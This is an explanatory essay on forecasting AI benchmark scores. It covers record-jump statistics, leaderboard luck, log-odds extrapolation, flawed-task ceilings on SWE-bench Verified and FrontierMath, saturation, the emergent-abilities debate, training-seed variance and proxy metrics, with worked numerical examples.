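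A large jump is therefore much more likely on a young benchmark, in both columns. But young benchmarks are no more likely to surprise a forecaster who knows how large their steps usually are. In this model, the chance that a step will be at least 7.4 times its median is about 2% for both the fourth record and the 55th. About 2% of the model's actual errors were that large, which is some evidence that the assumed noise is realistic. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that improvements ten times larger than recent ones are rare, at most about one in fifty, but possible.

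The bottom row of the table is speculative because it describes the 55th improvement, and the model was fitted to benchmarks with at most 13. If the median step on the fast benchmark shrank exponentially, and matched the table at the 4th and 13th improvements, it would be about 0.018 at the 55th instead of 0.135.

### Weaknesses of the model

The test was easy to pass because the missing item was always an improvement. Any positive forecast less than twice the actual step is therefore closer than a forecast of no improvement. With the amount of noise assumed in the model, guessing the median step would meet that condition about three-quarters of the time.

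Forecasting the score on a given date is harder, because there may be no new record by then. If the chance of a new record in the next three months is 40%, the persistence forecast has the smallest expected absolute error, even if the forecaster knows exactly how large the next step will be. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla added a simple model of waiting times and predicted world records eight weeks ahead with an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for the persistence forecast. This is better evidence of forecasting skill, but the improvement is smaller, and speedrunning has far more data than any AI benchmark.

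The number of records set is also a poor measure of a benchmark's age. The fourth improvement might come after four months or four years, and after five tiny records in a week, the model would predict much smaller steps. Missing results also distort the steps. If a leaderboard lists only every third record, about the share that Ott and colleagues estimated for Papers with Code, the steps look roughly twice as large and seem to shrink faster than they do.

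Erdil and Sevilla also left trend breaks for later work because they had too little data to test a model of them. Only a few of their speedrunning histories had a trend break, and none seemed to have more than one. Without trend breaks, the model treats the noise in each step as independent, which gives only a 0.4% chance that three steps in a row will each be at least 2.7 times the median. But a new method can make a series of steps larger, as neural networks did in the ImageNet contest after 2012, so the model probably underestimates the chance of a lasting acceleration.

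The claim about saturation is weaker than the claim about jumps. If b were below −1, the steps would shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, and progress would approach a limit. For speedruns, b was about −0.93, close to that threshold. For machine learning it was −0.57, so Erdil and Sevilla concluded that most benchmarks were far from their limits. However, the model uses only improvements. A benchmark adds no data after it stops improving, so the model can miss stagnation entirely. Ott and colleagues, who used the same website, classified 35% of their histories as showing early saturation or stagnation.

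The data end in 2021, as in Ott and colleagues' survey. Newer benchmarks may have different values of a and b, and many have far fewer test items, which adds noise unrelated to progress.

### Lucky records

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of problems, so it depends partly on luck. If a system solves half of all problems of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 43 of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43), or 7.6 points. About a third of the time, the score will be below 42% or above 58%. With 10,000 problems, the standard error would be half a point.

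Taking the best score makes this worse, because it selects systems that were lucky. Suppose ten teams test equally good systems on the 43 problems. If their luck is independent, the best score will be about 62% on average, although every system's true success rate is 50%. The scores are random draws from a fixed distribution, as in the simplest model of records, so the leaderboard will show about two improvements after the first score without any progress. In practice, the systems tend to fail on the same hard problems, which makes the effect smaller.

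Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on real leaderboards. They drew many random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the systems on each sample, and measured how much the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled the result to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks, two systems were tied for first place at 79.2% in early 2026. The estimated inflation was 0.9 points, which gives both an adjusted score of 78.3%.

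The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not confidently tell the top 13 systems apart. The comparison with past increases is rough, because the 0.9 points is an estimate for the leaders in early 2026 and the earlier records were probably inflated too. Still, forecasters should be careful about treating each of the 13 increases as real progress.

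Smaller benchmarks have larger errors. Xu and colleagues estimated that the leading score was 3.1 points too high on one benchmark with 50 tasks and 3.9 points too high on another. Halving this inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

The method was tested by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after. These figures are larger than the inflation on a full leaderboard because each half has fewer tasks. The method doesn't account for differences between repeated runs of the same system, or for developers who report only their best results, so the total inflation could be larger.

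A lucky record distorts a trend line in the same way as a score from an easier test, by adding a jump followed by a flat stretch. If the best systems really improve by 4 points a year and the record is 3.9 points too high, an equally careful measurement a year later might show almost no progress.

Repeated submissions can inflate scores further. In a contest with a public leaderboard, participants see each score and adjust their next submission, so they gradually fit the particular test items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that under Kaggle's system the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could make it ten times larger. They propose a leaderboard that keeps showing the old best score unless a new one beats it by a set margin. The bound on its error grows by about a quarter or less over the same range.

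When Blum and Hardt applied their rule to submissions from a Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed, because participants had not overfitted much. The rule can make a leaderboard look more jumpy even though it reduces the number of lucky records. With a margin of 1 point, three real gains of 0.4 points would appear as a single step of about a point.

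## Why straight lines fail on scores with a floor and a ceiling

Erdil and Sevilla measured improvements in log-odds because a percentage score can't go below 0% or above 100%. A rising straight line will eventually predict a score above 100%. Its predictions usually become inaccurate long before that, and whether they are too high or too low depends on when the forecaster drew the line.

The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

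log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has log-odds of 2.2, and 10% has log-odds of −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Going from 50% to 73% adds one unit, and so does going from 95% to 98.1%, because both changes multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.72.

To turn log-odds x back into a score, one calculates p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The graph of this formula is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. Suppose the best systems improve steadily, by one log-odds unit a year:

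| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score (%) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Gain (points) | | 2.9 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

The yearly gain in points grows about eightfold and then shrinks again, although the underlying rate of progress stays constant. A line through the scores for years 0 and 1 predicts 14% for year 4, but the actual score is 50%. A line through years 3 and 4 is exactly right for year 5, but it is 8 points too high for year 6 and predicts 119% for year 7.

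If the log-odds rise by r units a year, a score of p (as a fraction) rises by r × p × (1 − p) a year. With r = 1, that is 25 points a year at a score of 50%, 16 points at 20% or 80%, and less than 5 points at 5% or 95%. A straight line is therefore a reasonable approximation in the middle of the scale. Near the floor, an apparent trend break may be only the lower bend of the curve, so it helps to check whether the log-odds also began rising faster.

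### How the mix of tasks sets the steepness

The steepness of the curve depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose each system solves every task below some level of difficulty, and that level rises steadily from one system to the next. The score then goes from 0 to 100% in one step if all the tasks are equally hard, but climbs slowly if some are much harder than others.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, express this as

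score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, C is the system's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The score is 50% when the two are equal. The slope α is large when the tasks are similar in difficulty and small when they vary a lot. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

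Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 log-odds units, or 4.4/(0.55 × α) years at that pace. That is eight years if the slope α is 1 and two years if it is 4. The choice of tasks therefore partly determines how fast the score will rise, and a forecaster can't apply one benchmark's rate in points per year to another.

Ho and colleagues chose a logistic curve mainly for simplicity, but the difficulty of a benchmark's problems can follow other patterns. If half are school problems and half are research problems, the score may climb to 50%, stay there for years and then climb again. A logistic curve fitted during the pause would put the ceiling at about half its true height.

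New benchmarks are especially hard to place on the curve because most models score close to zero on them. Such scores show that the tasks are hard, but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their own method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A forecaster who overestimates a benchmark's difficulty will expect the steep part of the curve too late.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

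FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original set of 50 problems, of which 48 are private and count towards the score. In mid-July 2025, the best score was 6.3%, or 3 problems, and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 19%, or 9 problems. A score of 48% for May 2026 is less well documented. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name had scored 98%. Epoch AI had by then replaced the problem set with a corrected one.

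Between the first two scores, the record rose by 6 problems in four months. A linear forecast therefore adds another 15 problems over the ten months to September 2026, which gives 24 of 48, or 50%. In log-odds, the record rose from −2.71 to −1.47 over the same four months, or 0.31 a month. Ten more months at that pace would bring it to 1.64, which is a score of 84%.

| Scores used | Linear forecast for September 2026 | Log-odds forecast |
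|---|---|---|
| July and November 2025 | 50% | 84% |
| July 2025 and May 2026 | 65% | 72% |

All four forecasts are too low. Including the later score improves the linear forecast, which had missed the start of the steep part. It worsens the log-odds forecast, because the log-odds rose more slowly between November and May than before.

With so few problems, the forecasts are also very uncertain. Epoch AI gives a standard error of 6 points for Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19%. Scores one standard error lower and higher, 13% and 25%, would have given log-odds forecasts of 53% and 95%, and linear forecasts of 30% and 72%. A model can also solve different problems on repeated runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total.

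### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. At its release in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 24 July the record was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then raised it to 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (3 September 2026). All three scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software around a model during the test. With memory features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9%.

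The record rose by almost 30 points in the four months to 24 July. A straight line adds another 10 points over the next six weeks and gives 40% for 3 September, which is about 23 points too low. In log-odds, the record rose from −5.3 to −0.8 over the same four months. Continuing at that pace for six more weeks gives 0.7, or 66%, which is only 3 points too high.

That accuracy was partly luck. Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a repost of an announcement by ARC Prize, gives a record of 1.5% on 1 June. Including that score changes the forecasts a great deal:

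| Date of forecast | Scores used | Linear forecast for 3 September | Log-odds forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 0.5% (March), 1.5% (June) | 3% | 7% |
| 24 July | 0.5% (March), 30.2% (July) | 40% | 66% |
| 24 July | 1.5% (June), 30.2% (July) | 52% | 85% |

In June, both methods would have been wrong by more than 55 points. By late July, the choice of starting score mattered most, and a forecaster could have defended using either the March or the June score.

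Log-odds are unstable near zero because small differences in score become large differences in log-odds. At the release of ARC-AGI-3, xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. That 0.1-point gap is 0.69 log-odds units, the same as the gap between 50% and 67%. The log-odds forecast made from the March and July scores would have been 77% if the March record had been 0.1% instead of 0.5%, and 61% if it had been 1%. The linear forecast would have stayed at 40% in both cases.

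A score of exactly zero has no log-odds. Statisticians sometimes add half a right answer and half a wrong one, which turns 0 out of 48 into about 1%. But any forecast that starts from this score depends on the size of the adjustment.

ARC-AGI-3 calls for extra caution because its score depends on how efficiently a system completes levels, as well as how many it completes. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system used, and squares the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A score could therefore rise from 25% to 100% without the system completing any more levels, so the argument about the mix of difficulties doesn't fully apply. It may still apply fairly well in practice. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand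 a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do, so much of the score depends on how many games they understand.

On both benchmarks, the linear forecasts were too low because they used scores from the lower half of the scale. The log-odds forecasts from the same pairs of scores were always higher, which helped when the score rose steeply. This is weak evidence that log-odds work better in general, since both benchmarks are well known partly because their scores rose so fast. If a benchmark had stalled at 20%, the linear forecast would have been more accurate than the log-odds forecast, and the persistence forecast would have been the most accurate of the three.

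The linear forecast for ARC-AGI-3 is now likely to be too high rather than too low. A line through the July and September scores passes 100% around 20 October 2026, while the log-odds forecast for that date is 89%.

### Ceilings below 100%

Log-odds forecasts assume that a perfect score is possible. On many benchmarks it isn't, because some tasks have wrong answers or unfair tests.

In each SWE-bench Verified task, a system has to fix a reported software problem and pass tests it can't see. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best system or person. In one task, the tests require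 a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

That makes about 82 of the 500 tasks flawed (16.4%), which suggests a ceiling of 83.6%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which OpenAI describes as a slowdown. Systems had eliminated 24% of the remaining failures if 100% was possible, but 69% of the avoidable failures if the ceiling was 83.6%, which would be fast progress. A straight line through the two scores reaches 86.9% after another six months, above the estimated ceiling.

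However, systems can exceed a ceiling of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which it had apparently seen in training. Estimates of the ceiling also depend on who looks for flaws and how. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites Epoch's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%. A replacement benchmark can have the same problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

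FrontierMath had similar faults. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. The changes raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

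These faults might explain most of the error in the log-odds forecasts for Tier 4. A forecaster who knows the limits of a score can use them in the formula:

adjusted log-odds = ln((p − floor) / (ceiling − p))

Random guessing gives 25% on a test with four options per question, so the floor is 25%. For Tier 4 the floor is close to zero. If all 19 of the faulty problems were impossible, the ceiling of the original set was 31 out of 50, or 62%. With that ceiling, both pairs of scores in the earlier table give a forecast of 93% of the achievable maximum. If the corrected problems are all solvable, the forecast for the new set is also 93%, or about 38 of its 41 private problems. Astra's 98% is 40 of 41.

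This calculation relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in November 2025 how many problems were faulty. In January 2026, Epoch AI announced fixes to two Tier 4 problems, far fewer than it corrected or removed in June. The calculation also relies on an extreme assumption, because models may have been able to solve some of the faulty problems.

### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

A forecaster could try to estimate the ceiling from the scores by fitting a logistic curve whose upper limit is free to vary. This rarely works before the score reaches about half the ceiling. The table compares the steady improvement from the first example with a curve that has a ceiling of 60% and the same scores in years 0 and 2.

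| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a ceiling of 100% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 88.1 | 98.2 |
| Score with a ceiling of 60% | 1.8 | 4.8 | 11.9 | 39.9 | 56.5 | 59.5 |

In year 1 the curves are 0.1 points apart. On a benchmark with 50 problems, the year 1 score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the data can't show which curve is right. By year 6 the forecasts differ by almost 32 points.

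The curves are so similar at first because a logistic curve grows almost exponentially while it is far below its ceiling. Lowering the ceiling has nearly the same effect on these early scores as moving the midpoint later, so different combinations of the two can fit about equally well. The scores show signs of a ceiling only when growth starts to slow, and even then the slowdown might have another cause, such as a cluster of harder tasks.

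Human scores are a poor substitute for knowing a benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the benchmark's public games. Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features shows that the ceiling for the private games is close to 100%. A forecaster who had used the average human score as the ceiling would have set it too low by about half the scale.

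### Which benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* to find out how common saturation is and which benchmarks are less prone to it. They took candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from highly cited papers, and kept those with clear scoring rules and sufficiently recent leaderboard data. Twenty-three researchers then recorded properties such as each benchmark's age, size, language and type of answer.

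To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compared the best score with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the scores are equal, and close to 0 if the gap is much larger than chance would produce. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

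That count depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best scores are 90% and 86%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. This gives a standard error of 10 points and a high index of 0.86. Using all 400 questions gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a low index of 0.05. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29, which would be lower with the usual standard error.

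Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of test questions were most consistently linked to saturation. The link with question count is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores.

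Several common precautions against saturation made little difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private, so the study could have missed a benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts, however, seemed to last longer than others of the same age.

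These results are weaker evidence about how fast a benchmark saturates, because Akhtar and colleagues compared young and old benchmarks at one point in time rather than following each one from its release. If developers stop reporting a benchmark soon after systems solve it, it is less likely to be in the sample, so the measured share of old benchmarks that are saturated may be too low. Still, if more than 40% of benchmarks under two years old have top scores this close together, a forecaster should take seriously the possibility that even a new benchmark will plateau.

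The top systems on a benchmark can score close together even when they are far from its ceiling. The index ignores how high the scores are, so a benchmark with its top five systems tied at 20% would count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and note that a new kind of model can end it. The persistence forecast can be wrong by at most 5 points when the five systems are tied at 95%, but by as much as 80 when they are tied at 20%.

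## When all-or-nothing scoring turns steady improvement into a jump

A benchmark score can rise steeply because the tasks are similar in difficulty, or because of how each task is scored. Many benchmarks give no credit for partly correct answers, so a system that gets 19 of a task's 20 steps right scores zero on that task, the same as a system that gets every step wrong.

Suppose each task has 20 steps and a single mistake makes the whole task count as a failure. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes a task with probability p^20.

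| Steps right (score with partial credit) | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (all-or-nothing score) | 1.2% | 3.9% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| Extra points of tasks completed per extra point of reliability | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 16.5 |

If reliability rises by 5 points a year, from 85% to 90% to 95%, a line through the first two partial-credit scores predicts the third exactly, but a line through the first two all-or-nothing scores predicts about 20% when the actual score is 36%.

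A forecaster who knows that the tasks have 20 steps can correct for this by taking the twentieth root of each score. Scores of 3.9% and 12% then become per-step success rates of 85% and 90%. Extending those in a straight line gives 95% per step, or 36% of tasks completed. This correction is less reliable for real tasks, because they vary in length, systems sometimes fix their own mistakes, and mistakes tend to cluster in the harder tasks. For example, if a system gets every step right in half the tasks and 90% of steps right in the other half, its average per-step success rate is 95%, but it completes 56% of tasks instead of 36%.

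The correction is also useless when the score is zero. A system with 80% reliability per step would fail every task on a 50-task benchmark more than half the time, and a forecaster would then see no sign of the progress already made.

Multiple-choice questions can hide progress too, even though they need only one answer. A model might give the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong option 28%, and so answer incorrectly. A slightly better model might give them 28% and 26%, and answer correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, where an underlying score rises gradually but the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold. As with task difficulty, the average over many questions jumps only if a model crosses many of their thresholds at about the same time.

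### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Researchers have argued about this effect mostly in connection with "emergent abilities" of language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. They measured size by the number of parameters and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their examples included eight tasks on which models performed at or near chance up to a certain size and then did much better. Four of them were:

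| Task | Little or no ability | Clear ability |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | smaller GPT-3 models | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (2 × 10^22 operations) |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | models up to about 10 billion parameters (10^22 operations) | models with 70 to 280 billion (3–5 × 10^23) |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | smaller Gopher models | Gopher with 280 billion (5 × 10^23) |
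| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | GPT-3 and Chinchilla, up to about 5 × 10^23 operations | PaLM with 540 billion (2.5 × 10^24) |

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Word in Context also shows how people can misread flat scores. When GPT-3 failed the test, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM later passed without the major changes they had suggested.

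Wei and colleagues knew the scoring rule might be partly responsible for the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they measured loss as well as accuracy. Loss is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability, and it improved even among small models whose accuracy was close to chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because some jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

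BIG-bench had its own measures of how smoothly a score rises with model size. Linearity is high when the score rises steadily, and breakthroughness is high when it rises suddenly. Later researchers took this formula from BIG-bench under the name "emergence score":

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median squared change between neighbouring models)

The emergence score is negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the emergence score is the range divided by the median change, 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5. Four evenly spaced scores would give 3. The survey objects that 8.5 is below the threshold that critics of emergence used, although the last step looks like a jump.

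The formula is also very sensitive to noise in the flat part of the curve. Scores of 5, 6, 5 and 90% give 85, but changing the second score to 7% halves the result to 42.5. On a small benchmark, that one-point difference could easily be luck.

### Making jumps disappear and appear

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. They start from the observation that a model's loss per token usually falls smoothly as the model grows. A token is a short piece of text, such as a digit or part of a word. If an answer has L tokens, and mistakes are independent, then

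chance that one token is right = e^(−loss)

chance that the whole answer is right = e^(−L × loss)

Halving the loss per token from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the chance of getting a single token right from 45% to 67%, but raises the chance of getting a whole five-token answer right only from 2% to 14%. Halving the loss again, to 0.2, raises these chances to 82% and 37%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, scores improved smoothly with model size.

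They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Its accuracy had looked like zero because the original test had too few questions to detect a low success rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 metrics in BIG-bench. In a separate list of emergent abilities that a researcher had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under two metrics: one gives credit only if the output matches the right answer exactly, and the other only if the right option has the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the models' probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

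The 92% is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because most BIG-bench tasks may well use those two metrics anyway. The other 8% of jumps appeared under different metrics, but that doesn't show they would remain if the metric were changed.

In the most persuasive test, Schaeffer and colleagues took image-processing networks that improved smoothly with size and created jumps by changing the scoring rule. One kind of network compressed and reconstructed photos, and its average error fell steadily as the network grew. When the researchers instead counted the photos whose error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photos seemed to appear suddenly. They produced similar jumps in reading handwritten digits by giving credit only when a network correctly identified every digit in a set of up to five.

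These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models might still have emergent abilities. They couldn't test several of the models in Wei and colleagues' examples, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which were private.

### Which jumps remain

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One objection is that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one serious bug may be useless. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute therefore depends partly on what a metric shows about mastery of the task, as well as on its mathematical form. A forecasting question about accuracy is resolved by the accuracy score, even if edit distance improves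 smoothly.

A smooth metric can also improve for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a model that learns that the answer to a sum should be a number will give every number a higher probability, including the right one, so its loss falls even if it still can't add.

The other objection is that some jumps remain under a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, at intermediate points in their training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only after the pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting general text, fell below a threshold.

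If models of different sizes share the same threshold, a forecaster could use it to predict when a new model will gain the ability. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that most of its toy models acquired a given skill at about the same loss despite differing in size, although in one setting the smallest model did so at a loss about 0.02 higher. But a forecaster can only learn the threshold from a model that has already crossed it, so this method is little help with abilities that no model has yet.

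Newer studies also found abrupt changes within a single training run. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that swing between different ways of generalising as they train. The swings appear even when the researchers measure probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, but the same models were stable on ten common datasets, including maths word problems and general-knowledge questions. This suggests that ordinary benchmarks may miss such swings, or that the swings have little effect on benchmark scores.

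A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that metrics explain some but not all of the reported jumps. That seems right, but it gives forecasters no rule for predicting which kind of jump a benchmark will have.

### Luck in training

Some jumps may depend on which training run researchers happen to look at. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of a small model at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

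At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some copies learned a method that worked on longer numbers, while others failed almost completely. As the models got larger, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when successful copies began to outnumber failed ones. In a similar experiment on counting, one seed produced a sudden jump as model size increased, and another produced an almost straight line.

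The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so these jumps weren't just an effect of the scoring rule. There was also a real threshold, since no model with only one layer could handle the longer numbers, but it was well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

Training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, an existing family of models. They replaced parts of the final layers with random values and continued training. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, some still scored close to zero while the rest scored 25% or more, and above 20% every copy scored at about chance level or better. A larger model, with 1.5 billion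 parameters, consistently scored at about chance level or better at 10%.

Since 25% is chance level, the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This kind of jump has little to do with knowledge of the 57 subjects. Developers rarely train the largest models more than once, so it is unclear how often they vary this much between runs.

If they do vary, the variation affects leaderboards, which show the best result from many developers. Suppose five laboratories train similar models, and each has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, so the record will probably jump even though a typical model of that size fails. With a 5% chance each, the record would still have a 23% chance of jumping.

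### Whether smoother measures improve forecasts

A smooth measure is easier to extrapolate, but the forecaster still has to convert the result into a benchmark score, which can magnify small errors. In the 20-step example, a forecast of 97% reliability per step implies that the system completes 54% of tasks. It would complete 44% if the true figure were 96%, and 67% if it were 98%. With partial-credit scores, the forecaster could have seen that a steep rise was coming, but a one-point error in reliability would still have moved the final forecast by 10 points or more.

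The smooth measure also has to be relevant to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on six difficult reasoning benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Patel and colleagues instead measured how well a model predicts a good solution written by someone else. They fed the solution into the model and scored its predictions at each token, for example by checking whether the next token was among its five most likely choices. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps, so these proxy metrics can show progress while accuracy is still close to chance. Combining 80 of them raised the rank correlation to 0.81 on held-out benchmarks.

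They then tested forecasts of accuracy during the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose intermediate versions are public. They used results from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared a curve based on a proxy metric, a curve based on the loss on web text, and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fitted directly to accuracy against the logarithm of training steps.

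| Error in final accuracy (points) | Proxy metric | Loss | Sigmoid fitted to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most sensible continuation of a text, the sigmoid fitted the early results well but overshot the final accuracy by more than 10 points. A good fit to early results is therefore poor evidence of a good forecast. But the sigmoid was slightly too low on Winogrande, and it was the most accurate method on BoolQ and OpenBookQA.

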